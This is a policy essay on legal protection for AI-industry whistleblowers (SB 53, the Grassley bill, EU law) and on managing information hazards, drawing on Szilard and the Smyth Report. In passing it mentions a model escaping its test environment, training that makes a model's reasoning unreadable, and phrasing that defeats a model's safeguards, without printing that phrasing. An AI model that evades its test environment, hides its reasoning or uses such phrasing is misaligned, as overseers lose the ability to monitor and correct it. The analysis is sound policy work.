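Insiders may also put a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, and may use it on similar terms when suing an employer for retaliation. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the person it failed to notify. The immunity does not excuse breaking into files the insider had no right to open.

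Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a court applying the Act's immunity to a dismissed manager who had given her former employer's trade secrets to her attorney. A court had ordered that disclosure, so the ruling is weak evidence of how judges would treat an insider who disclosed secrets on their own initiative.

The immunity covers only claims under trade secret law, so a company could still sue for breach of contract if the whistleblower had signed an NDA. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers on public policy grounds, but few people can predict whether a court will do so in their case. Prosecution is less likely. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison, but it requires intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner,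 and a person giving a sincere warning doesn't have that intent.

Suppose the evaluator sends the test logs to a state official three weeks before the release. The report is confidential and goes to an official, so it passes the first two parts of the legal test. It probably fails the last part, because American law has no general ban on releasing a model that did badly in a safety test. The immunity would cover a report that the company had cheated on its taxes, but not one that its model helps amateurs make a biological weapon. LawAI uses an almost identical example and finds the same gap in California's general whistleblower law, which also requires a breach of some law or regulation.

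Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has narrowed the gap. The enacted law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's framework rules out releasing a model with this weakness, the planned release is a suspected violation, and the evaluator can claim the federal immunity. If the framework is vague, the release may not violate it. Insiders are therefore better protected at companies with strict written commitments, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making them.

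### SB 53 and the federal bills

SB 53 also has a whistleblower chapter, and members of Congress have proposed federal equivalents. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) with five colleagues from both parties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That month, Representative Jay Obernolte released *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a much broader draft law with a whistleblower section.

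| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence-bill amendment | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What counts | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A breach of federal law on AI, and perhaps other dangers through a cross-reference |
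| Permitted audiences | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or covered colleagues with power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to act |
| NDAs | The company may not make or enforce one that prevents a protected report | No contract can waive the protection | No contract can waive the protection |
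| Trade secrets | No immunity, but employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests | No specific provision | No specific provision in the whistleblower section |

SB 53 covers the kind of danger shown in the evaluator's logs. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. But its whistleblower chapter protects only employees whose job includes managing such risks. A member of the company's safety team could send the logs to the attorney general and be protected, but the evaluator who produced them could not.

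The draft that LawAI analysed would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. LawAI also objected that the draft's list of routes to catastrophe left out serious dangers, such as a model that gives excellent guidance on bombing people with conventional explosives. That objection still applies to the enacted law, which mentions only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

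The Grassley bill sets a lower threshold, a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades. However, the bill protects reports of a *failure to appropriately respond* to such a danger. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) argues that an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase. In the evaluator's case, the company would call the managers' discussion an appropriate response, and the evaluator would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the discussion was inadequate.

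They also found a gap in who the bill covers. Evaluators whom the developer pays directly are covered as independent contractors. But many evaluators work for a separate testing organisation that has its own agreement with the developer, and on a plain reading the bill doesn't protect them against the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues say the defence-bill amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already named independent contractors.

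The bill may leave another gap involving trade secrets. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information. If an insider reports a danger that breaks no law, and the report includes a trade secret, the 2016 immunity does not apply, so the employer could argue that the report was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to any confidential report that the bill protects.

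Obernolte's draft defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, which would bring back the evaluator's original problem. It also adds disclosures covered by two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. This may protect disclosures about dangers that break no federal law, but Congress wrote those paragraphs for government staff, and a court would have to decide how they apply to a private company. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that would include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

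California's SB 53 goes further on NDAs than the federal proposals, under which no contract could waive the protection. That would help an employee who knows the law and is prepared to test it more than one who believes a broad NDA and keeps quiet. SB 53 forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent protected reports, though only for the employees it covers. Gitau and colleagues recommend a federal ban on terms that could discourage reporting, modelled on the SEC's existing rule.

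SB 53 also makes it harder for a company to hide why it dismissed an employee. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That would help in disputes like the one between OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in 2026, but only if the report went to a permitted audience. Outside evaluators such as METR are not a permitted audience, so the communications that Tomek Korbak said led to his firing would probably not qualify.

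SB 53 is the only one of these texts known to have become law by December 2026. In July, Grassley's bill was still in a Senate committee, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracker (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Obernolte published his draft to collect comments before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). On 23 July, he introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

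### When European law protects going public

None of the American laws and bills discussed here protects disclosure to the press or the public. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive does, under certain conditions. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of that Act.

The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and the staff of contractors and suppliers, so an evaluator at a separate testing organisation would qualify. The directive still requires a breach of EU law, but the AI Act makes a breach easier to show because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a model with a known, unrepaired weakness of this kind might be a breach.

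OpenAI's note for its EU staff indicates that people may go public if an authority fails to act in time, if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if telling an authority would be likely to backfire. The authority has three months, or six in justified cases. An evaluator with only three weeks could not wait that long and would have to rely on the exception for imminent or manifest danger, which can include a risk of irreversible damage.

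A report or public disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets. The person must have reasonable grounds to think disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. This requirement protects the public as well as the company, because the evaluator could justify publishing that the safeguards fail but would struggle to justify publishing the phrasing that defeats them.

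The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 contains a broader exception. A court must reject a company's trade secret claim if the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. *Misconduct* and *wrongdoing* can include legal conduct, and the exception does not limit whom the person may tell. It is only a defence against such claims, though, and does not stop an employer from dismissing the person. European protection may also be of little use to someone whose job and employer are both in San Francisco.

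Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress adopt similar conditions for going public. They would exclude classified information, including the nuclear weapons data that federal secrecy law already protects, but they suggest no exclusion for unclassified instructions that would help an attacker. An insider who met their conditions might publish a working method of defeating a model's safeguards and still claim protection, which a necessity test like the European one would prevent.

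### Sorting what an insider knows

It is easier to decide what a protected report should contain after considering separately how useful each fact would be to a rival, an attacker and a regulator.

| Information | Could a rival use it? | Could an attacker use it? | Does a regulator need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result, such as 40 correct answers in 50 trials | Slightly, as a clue to performance | Slightly, as a sign that an attempt is worthwhile | Yes |
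| An incident, such as a model escaping its test environment | Rarely | Sometimes, if the weakness remains | Yes |
| A skipped safeguard | Rarely | Yes, until the company restores it | Yes |
| The size of a training run | Yes, as a guide to cost and strategy | Rarely | Sometimes, to decide which rules apply |
| A training technique | Yes | Mostly if the attacker can train large models | Only if the technique causes the danger |
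| Model weights | Yes, fully | Yes, fully | Almost never as a copy, since it can test the model through controlled access |

The first three kinds of information are mainly safety facts. The company may call them confidential, but they are of little use to a rival, and a regulator needs them to act effectively. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An insider who reports such an incident through a permitted channel is therefore disclosing information that the company itself has a duty to report.

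A fact can be dangerous to publish even if it is not a trade secret. Suppose a company has switched off the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents because the filter was slowing the system down. This news is useless to a competitor but useful to a poisoner. The insider should tell the regulator at once and the public only after the company has restored the filter, unless people need a warning to protect themselves.

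The size of a training run can be both a trade secret and a safety fact, because SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers. A hypothetical company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. If the company counts only the original run, it can treat the model as exempt.

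A rival would like to know how the company divides its computing power between the two stages of training. The regulator at first needs to know only that the total passes the threshold when later training is included, and can then demand the figures from the company. Insiders can handle many hard cases this way, by reporting the legally important conclusion and leaving out the commercially valuable numbers behind it.

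It works less well when the training technique is itself the source of danger, like the method in the earlier example that made a model's reasoning unreadable. If the company says it has solved the problem, an official cannot judge that claim without knowing something about the method. The insider then needs a confidential channel that can receive trade secrets. In the United States, the 2016 immunity would cover such a report only if the technique, or what the company said about it, seemed to break a law.

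### Redacted safety documents

Companies do some of this sorting themselves when they publish safety documents. SB 53 lets a developer make redactions needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

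The law thus allows redactions to prevent either commercial harm or public danger, and the company makes the first decision about both. If a published report included the note "results of one biological evaluation removed to protect trade secrets", readers would at least learn that the company had run an evaluation and did not want the result known. An insider covered by the law who knows that the result is merely embarrassing, not a trade secret, can report the redaction to the attorney general, because unnecessary redactions breach the transparency rules.

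SB 53 does not require the developer to send the unredacted version to the state. Obernolte's draft has a stronger check, since licensed outside auditors would see unredacted material and the federal official in charge could demand their full reports, which would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An auditor who found that a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the US attorney general within seven days. This duty would resolve the evaluator's dilemma only for licensed auditors.

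### The objection that protection would license theft

LawAI gives the main argument against very broad protection. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could get a competitor's weights and methods by hiring one of its employees and describing the transfer as a safety warning. Developers would then invest less in research, because their rivals would soon share the benefit. Protecting public disclosure of dangerous capabilities might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them.

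This is a good argument against a law that limits neither who may receive a report nor what it may contain, but each text compared here sets some limit. A report to an attorney general gives a rival nothing unless the government leaks it, and LawAI suggests addressing the companies' concern by protecting only reports to a designated, secure government office. Under so narrow a rule, an insider has no other protected way to report if that office is slow or uninterested. Grassley's bill provides an alternative by letting Congress receive reports, though having more recipients makes a leak more likely.

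Information given to the government sometimes leaks, and attackers break into government computers too. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but it lets California officials share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but they remain free to share the report. Leaving details out of a report therefore limits what a leak or breach could expose.

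For that reason, a whistleblower law should also limit what protected reports may contain. A reasonable rule would let insiders describe in confidence anything relevant to a danger, but would not protect them if they handed over source code, training data or model weights. An employee who told a regulator that the weights sat on a poorly guarded server would be protected, as Grassley's bill already intends, but one who copied the weights to prove it would not. The rule would reduce safety very little, because officials can inspect code or test a model on the company's premises, and it would exclude from protection the materials that a dishonest employee could most easily sell.

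A ban on disclosing "data" could cover test logs, which would leave the evaluator with an unsupported claim. The ban should therefore name training data specifically and let insiders hand over logs with the dangerous passages removed. For material they can't hand over, insiders could tell the official which files to demand, but this works only if the files still exist. SB 53's five-year retention rule applies only to information redacted from published documents, so a law that relied on inspection would also have to forbid a company from deleting relevant records once it learned of a report.

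## Leo Szilard: withholding results and warning Roosevelt, 1939–1945

In 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to withhold their results on uranium. He also looked for a way to tell a government what those results might mean. He feared what Hitler's government might do with the information. No statute specified what physicists studying uranium could publish or whom they should warn, and no employer or contract bound Szilard to silence, so his case shows an information hazard with almost no other grounds for secrecy.

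Szilard most wanted to withhold the average number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Neutrons are uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus, and one can split a uranium nucleus in two, which is called fission. In January 1939 several physicists suspected that each fission also releases new neutrons. If an average of two of these split further nuclei, one fission leads to two, then four, and after ten rounds to 1,024. If the average is 0.9, a thousand fissions shrink to about 350 after ten rounds and the reaction dies out. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms, so the number released has to be well above one for a chain reaction to keep going. Anyone who knew the number could therefore judge whether nuclear power, and perhaps a bomb, was worth a government's money.

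### A secret patent and a letter to Paris

Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He applied for a British patent the next year. Patents normally make inventions public, but he asked the government to keep this one secret. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. He hoped a secret military patent would make British officials look at the idea and pay for research, but they accepted the patent and did nothing more.

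In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the fullest history of the campaign, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patent, and found secrecy foreign to science. None of the mechanisms he then had in mind could in fact have worked. In December 1938 Szilard himself wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, but he reversed the request a few weeks later, when he learned of fission. He failed to convince people in 1935 because he had no evidence, which is a simpler problem than the credibility dilemma.

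By then he was in New York, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi of Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" to the idea of keeping fission research secret. By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi had wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger rather than preparing for it, as Szilard did.

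On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he asked for very little. He called the letter a precaution, meant to explain a cable he might send later if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

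Fermi's and Szilard's groups had just found the same thing, and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons.

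### Why Joliot refused

On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who shared Szilard's fears, cabled Joliot's colleague Hans Halban with a more definite plan. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing the papers until they were certain to do no harm, and meanwhile laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A team in Washington that had been working on neutrons from uranium also agreed, as did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, though he doubted that the secret would hold.

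Joliot and his colleagues discussed the cable at length. According to Weart, they disliked secrecy on principle and thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They might also lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power if someone else published first. They did not believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. A request from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They had also seen an American press report that wrongly said the Washington team had already announced their discovery.

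They cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and Joliot followed with a shorter message saying he would publish. On 19 April he wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of working on the question.

His condition was sound, but he and his colleagues overestimated how many laboratories it covered. They believed that scientists everywhere were racing to count the neutrons. Weart found only one other group doing a similar experiment, at Columbia, and it was already holding its papers back. A pact between New York and Paris might have kept the neutron count out of print for months, though a German team could have measured it in the meantime. Each group expected the other to publish, so silence seemed pointless. One refusal then freed everyone to publish. Theorists have since modelled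 this weakness for any secret that many people can each disclose alone.

The French estimated in a paper that *Nature* printed on 22 April that each uranium fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official uranium research followed in both countries.

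Even after the defeat, Szilard told Joliot in July that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions and that physicists might still set up "a sort of second line of defense".

### The withheld papers of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals kept publishing on the subject much as before. Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor, a device that keeps a chain reaction under control, could probably work, and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. He also used the paper as a threat. By his later account, he and Albert Einstein would let the government know that it would be published unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium.

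The threat helped bring about a meeting in April, but officials would not take charge of secrecy. Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary. Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He had recognized that withholding results hurt junior scientists most, and had proposed extra pay for physicists who gave up publications before they had made their names.

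In May, Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard about a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could itself undergo fission. Turner had not realised that this element, later named plutonium, offered a route to a bomb. He agreed to delay the paper. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not seen any connection with weapons. The lapse shows the risk of leaving such decisions to individual authors, who have no reason to ask for advice if they do not recognise a hazard.

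Protests from as far away as Britain helped a scheme that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun. Breit chaired a small committee on uranium papers at the National Research Council, and he asked journal editors to send him anything on fission before they printed it. His committee passed harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. It promised to publish the sensitive papers later with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. Berkeley researchers identified plutonium that winter and wrote up their discovery for the *Physical Review*, but Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details stayed out of print until after the war.

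Breit offered authors much the same protection for their priority as Weisskopf had offered Joliot. But Breit had an official position, and he needed a few editors to agree instead of every laboratory. The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but France was now collapsing.

### What the Germans did not learn about graphite

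The reactors these physicists had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, sided with Szilard this time, and the measurement went unpublished.

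German experimenters later wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons. Their project relied instead on heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

Later historians of the German project, among them Mark Walker, have doubted that the error mattered so much. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities in the graphite explained the bad result and told the army, but its officials still preferred heavy water, partly because of cost. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. The American project eventually cost about $2 billion, five times what its chief promoter had forecast in 1942. The safest conclusion is that secrecy left an enemy's mistake uncorrected and did the Americans little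 harm. It also kept the British from learning that graphite would work, and British scientists continued to consider it an unlikely choice.

### Flerov reads the silence

Breit's system could hide what American physicists had found, but readers could still see that the physicists had stopped publishing. TIME reported during the war that the country's scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

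Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. When he looked for new work on fission, he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and inferred that the United States had a secret project, according to the New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union restart its own research.

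His inference was correct, but it probably did not start the Soviet bomb project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet spies had already supplied better evidence. By October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote, Soviet intelligence had the text of a secret British report on the military use of atomic energy, according to Dyakov and Gurevich's history of the Ioffe Institute's part in the Soviet atomic project (2013). Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also trace the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports.

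Flerov still learned something the censors wanted to hide, without help from a spy. Experts can infer from a sudden gap in publication that a subject has become important, which makes the gap an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but evidently too few to disguise the change. An AI company that abruptly stops publishing on one kind of training gives its rivals a similar clue, so it should decide what to withhold before a field becomes active.

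### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939, after the pact to withhold results had failed, Szilard began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited Einstein, who knew the Belgian royal family, to ask him to warn Belgium. The plan changed when Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist who could speak to President Franklin Roosevelt in person. Szilard drafted a letter to the president, dated 2 August, and Einstein signed it. Sachs conveyed its contents to Roosevelt in October.

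The letter told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium had become probable and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though less certain. It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled. It asked him to appoint someone he trusted who would keep the government in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help speed up experiments, if necessary by finding private money. It did not ask for a bomb. The letter was close to ideal as an abstracted disclosure, because Roosevelt could learn of the danger and what he could do about it without needing the physics. Einstein's signature gave the warning the credibility that Szilard had lacked in Paris.

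Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October, Szilard asked for about $2,000 to buy graphite. An army colonel said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that, if so, perhaps the army's budget could be cut, and the colonel let them have the money. The committee promised $6,000 in all, but the physicists did not receive it until the spring of 1940.

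The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) gives the usual view that the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein instead traced the decisive change to 1941, when British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb and their envoy convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research. Bush then took over the work and pushed it towards production by late 1942. Wellerstein doubted the timetable would have differed much without the letter. The Briggs committee's slow, cheap work supports him, though that work may have kept some physicists on uranium who would otherwise have left for other war research.

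Szilard soon found that the government's secrecy could exclude him too. In the spring of 1940 Briggs planned a meeting on uranium without Szilard or Fermi, saying the matter was secret, and agreed to include them only after Sachs objected. In June Briggs dissolved an advisory group to which both belonged, because Congress might object to spending money on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. The physicists had begun their censorship as a temporary measure under their own control, but by 1943 the army ran it.

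The purpose of the work changed as well. Szilard had wanted the United States to be ready in case Germany built a bomb, but the German project never came near one. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the American programme continued, with Japan as the target. Szilard could not withdraw his warning after the original reason for it had gone. People now dispute whether similar warnings about AI would hasten a race.

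### The Franck Report and the petition

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had largely finished their part of the work by then and had time to think about what would follow. According to CERN Courier, they tried to tell policy makers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that many countries could build one if they obtained the material. In June 1945 a committee that included Szilard and was led by the physicist James Franck made this argument in a report to the secretary of war. The committee advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed first showing the bomb to other nations in an uninhabited place. It warned that a sudden attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. A panel of senior scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, answered that it saw no acceptable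 alternative to direct military use.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Harry Truman. Seventy people at Chicago signed the final version, dated 17 July. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to sign, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to exert such pressure. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the petition gained little support outside Chicago and the project's site at Oak Ridge. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project and had long disliked Szilard, tried to keep the petition from Truman, who did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

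Neither document contained instructions that would have helped anyone build a bomb, but the scientists still could not make their argument publicly because doing so would have revealed that the weapon existed. In the example of the evaluator, the existence of a danger is usually the safest part to disclose. In 1945 it was a military secret, and officials could reasonably fear that Japan would prepare for an attack. But the Franck committee wanted the government to reveal the bomb deliberately, and secrecy also kept citizens from discussing whether it should.

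The signatories of Szilard's 1945 petition chose a narrow audience with the power to act, as a careful insider should, but they could reach it only through the people whose plans they opposed. In 1939 Szilard had bypassed official channels with the help of a man who had direct access to the president. The 1945 petition went through the army, and Groves's office held it until 1 August.

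## The Smyth Report and the Progressive case: official limits on weapons knowledge

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima and eleven days after Groves's office forwarded Szilard's petition, the War Department published an official account of how the Manhattan Project had gone about making the bomb. Groves had commissioned it from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist and consultant to the project, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Department of Energy page.

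Smyth and Groves wanted *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* for different reasons. Smyth wrote in the preface that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for national policy and need information to carry it out wisely. He did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to everyone else. Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained additional information without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Thousands of people were about to leave the project, and the book showed them the limits of what they could disclose.

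### What Smyth could publish

Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up rules for what the Smyth Report could include. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* lists them in three groups.

- **Reasons to publish.** The item was important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
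- **Existing knowledge.** Competent scientists generally knew the item already, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
- **Low value to a bomb-maker.** The item had no real bearing on producing atomic bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. "Small" meant 15 scientists, of whom no more than five were senior.

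Smyth could not describe the construction of a bomb at all. Quist says that an item had to pass a test in each group, but the text he quotes joins the second and third groups with "or", and this looser reading fits the published book better. Smyth revealed which methods of making bomb material had worked, because Groves thought people would easily learn that from newspapers. That fact had a bearing on production, and no college laboratory could have established it in a year.

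The test of the 15 scientists is still useful because it measures how much work an adversary would save. But it works poorly for the evaluator's phrasing, because anyone who has the phrasing can use it on the model the same day, while a country that rediscovered some bomb physics still needed factories to use it.

In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2012) describes what was cut from one chapter. Smyth could state the general problem of designing the weapon but not the approaches to solving it. He had already left out nearly all numerical constants himself. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry removed, since an average scientist could not repeat that work without scarce supplies. Basic nuclear physics stayed. Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, got two paragraphs, although it had consumed a fifth of the project's resources.

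Other changes to the report had less to do with keeping useful information from foreign scientists. Smyth had to drop a remark criticizing the choice of Los Alamos as a site, as he had expected. Groves also asked him to name more people, because he feared that scientists who felt denied credit would reveal secrets while claiming it. Even so, chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters for years, complaining that he had left them out of the official history.

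### A deleted sentence and its Soviet readers

The Army's first printing, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence saying that an unforeseen effect had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Groves had considered this a borderline secret. Princeton University Press left the sentence out of its edition that September, evidently because someone had reconsidered.

In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. It mainly followed the Princeton edition, but it included, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had screened the report in great detail and that the fact about Hanford was no longer secret. His evidence shows that the Soviets compared the editions, but not how they used the sentence. A reader later found the sentence in the 1945 British edition and a 1947 American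 government reprint. The deletion therefore hid very little, and it could show a careful reader which sentence American officials regretted publishing.

People disagreed about whether the book as a whole helped the Soviet Union. Some critics at the time thought Groves had guarded the wrong information. In their view the overall picture was the valuable part, because it showed a newcomer which methods worked, and anyone who pursued those methods would find the details. Soviet publishers quickly translated the book and printed many copies. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he read it over two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners in Moscow. One of them, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, had known nothing about the bomb but could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or not understood.

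The other view is that Moscow already had better sources. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, serious Soviet work on a bomb began in early 1943, and intelligence about the Manhattan Project spurred it on for the next two years. The all-out programme began after Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that the weapon worked. The Smyth Report is therefore very unlikely to have caused the Soviet bomb. It may still have saved some time, because a printed book can brief a whole workforce, while few people see a spy's report.

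### Restricted data

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to lead a committee on what else to release. Quist quotes the committee's warning that concealing scientific information could not contribute to national security in the long term. The members accepted that tight control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty years.

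Congress chose tighter control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called *restricted data*. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming the common defence and security. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of the subject, Wilson (2021) says the category might never have existed if Groves had not leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while a congressional committee was working on the law.

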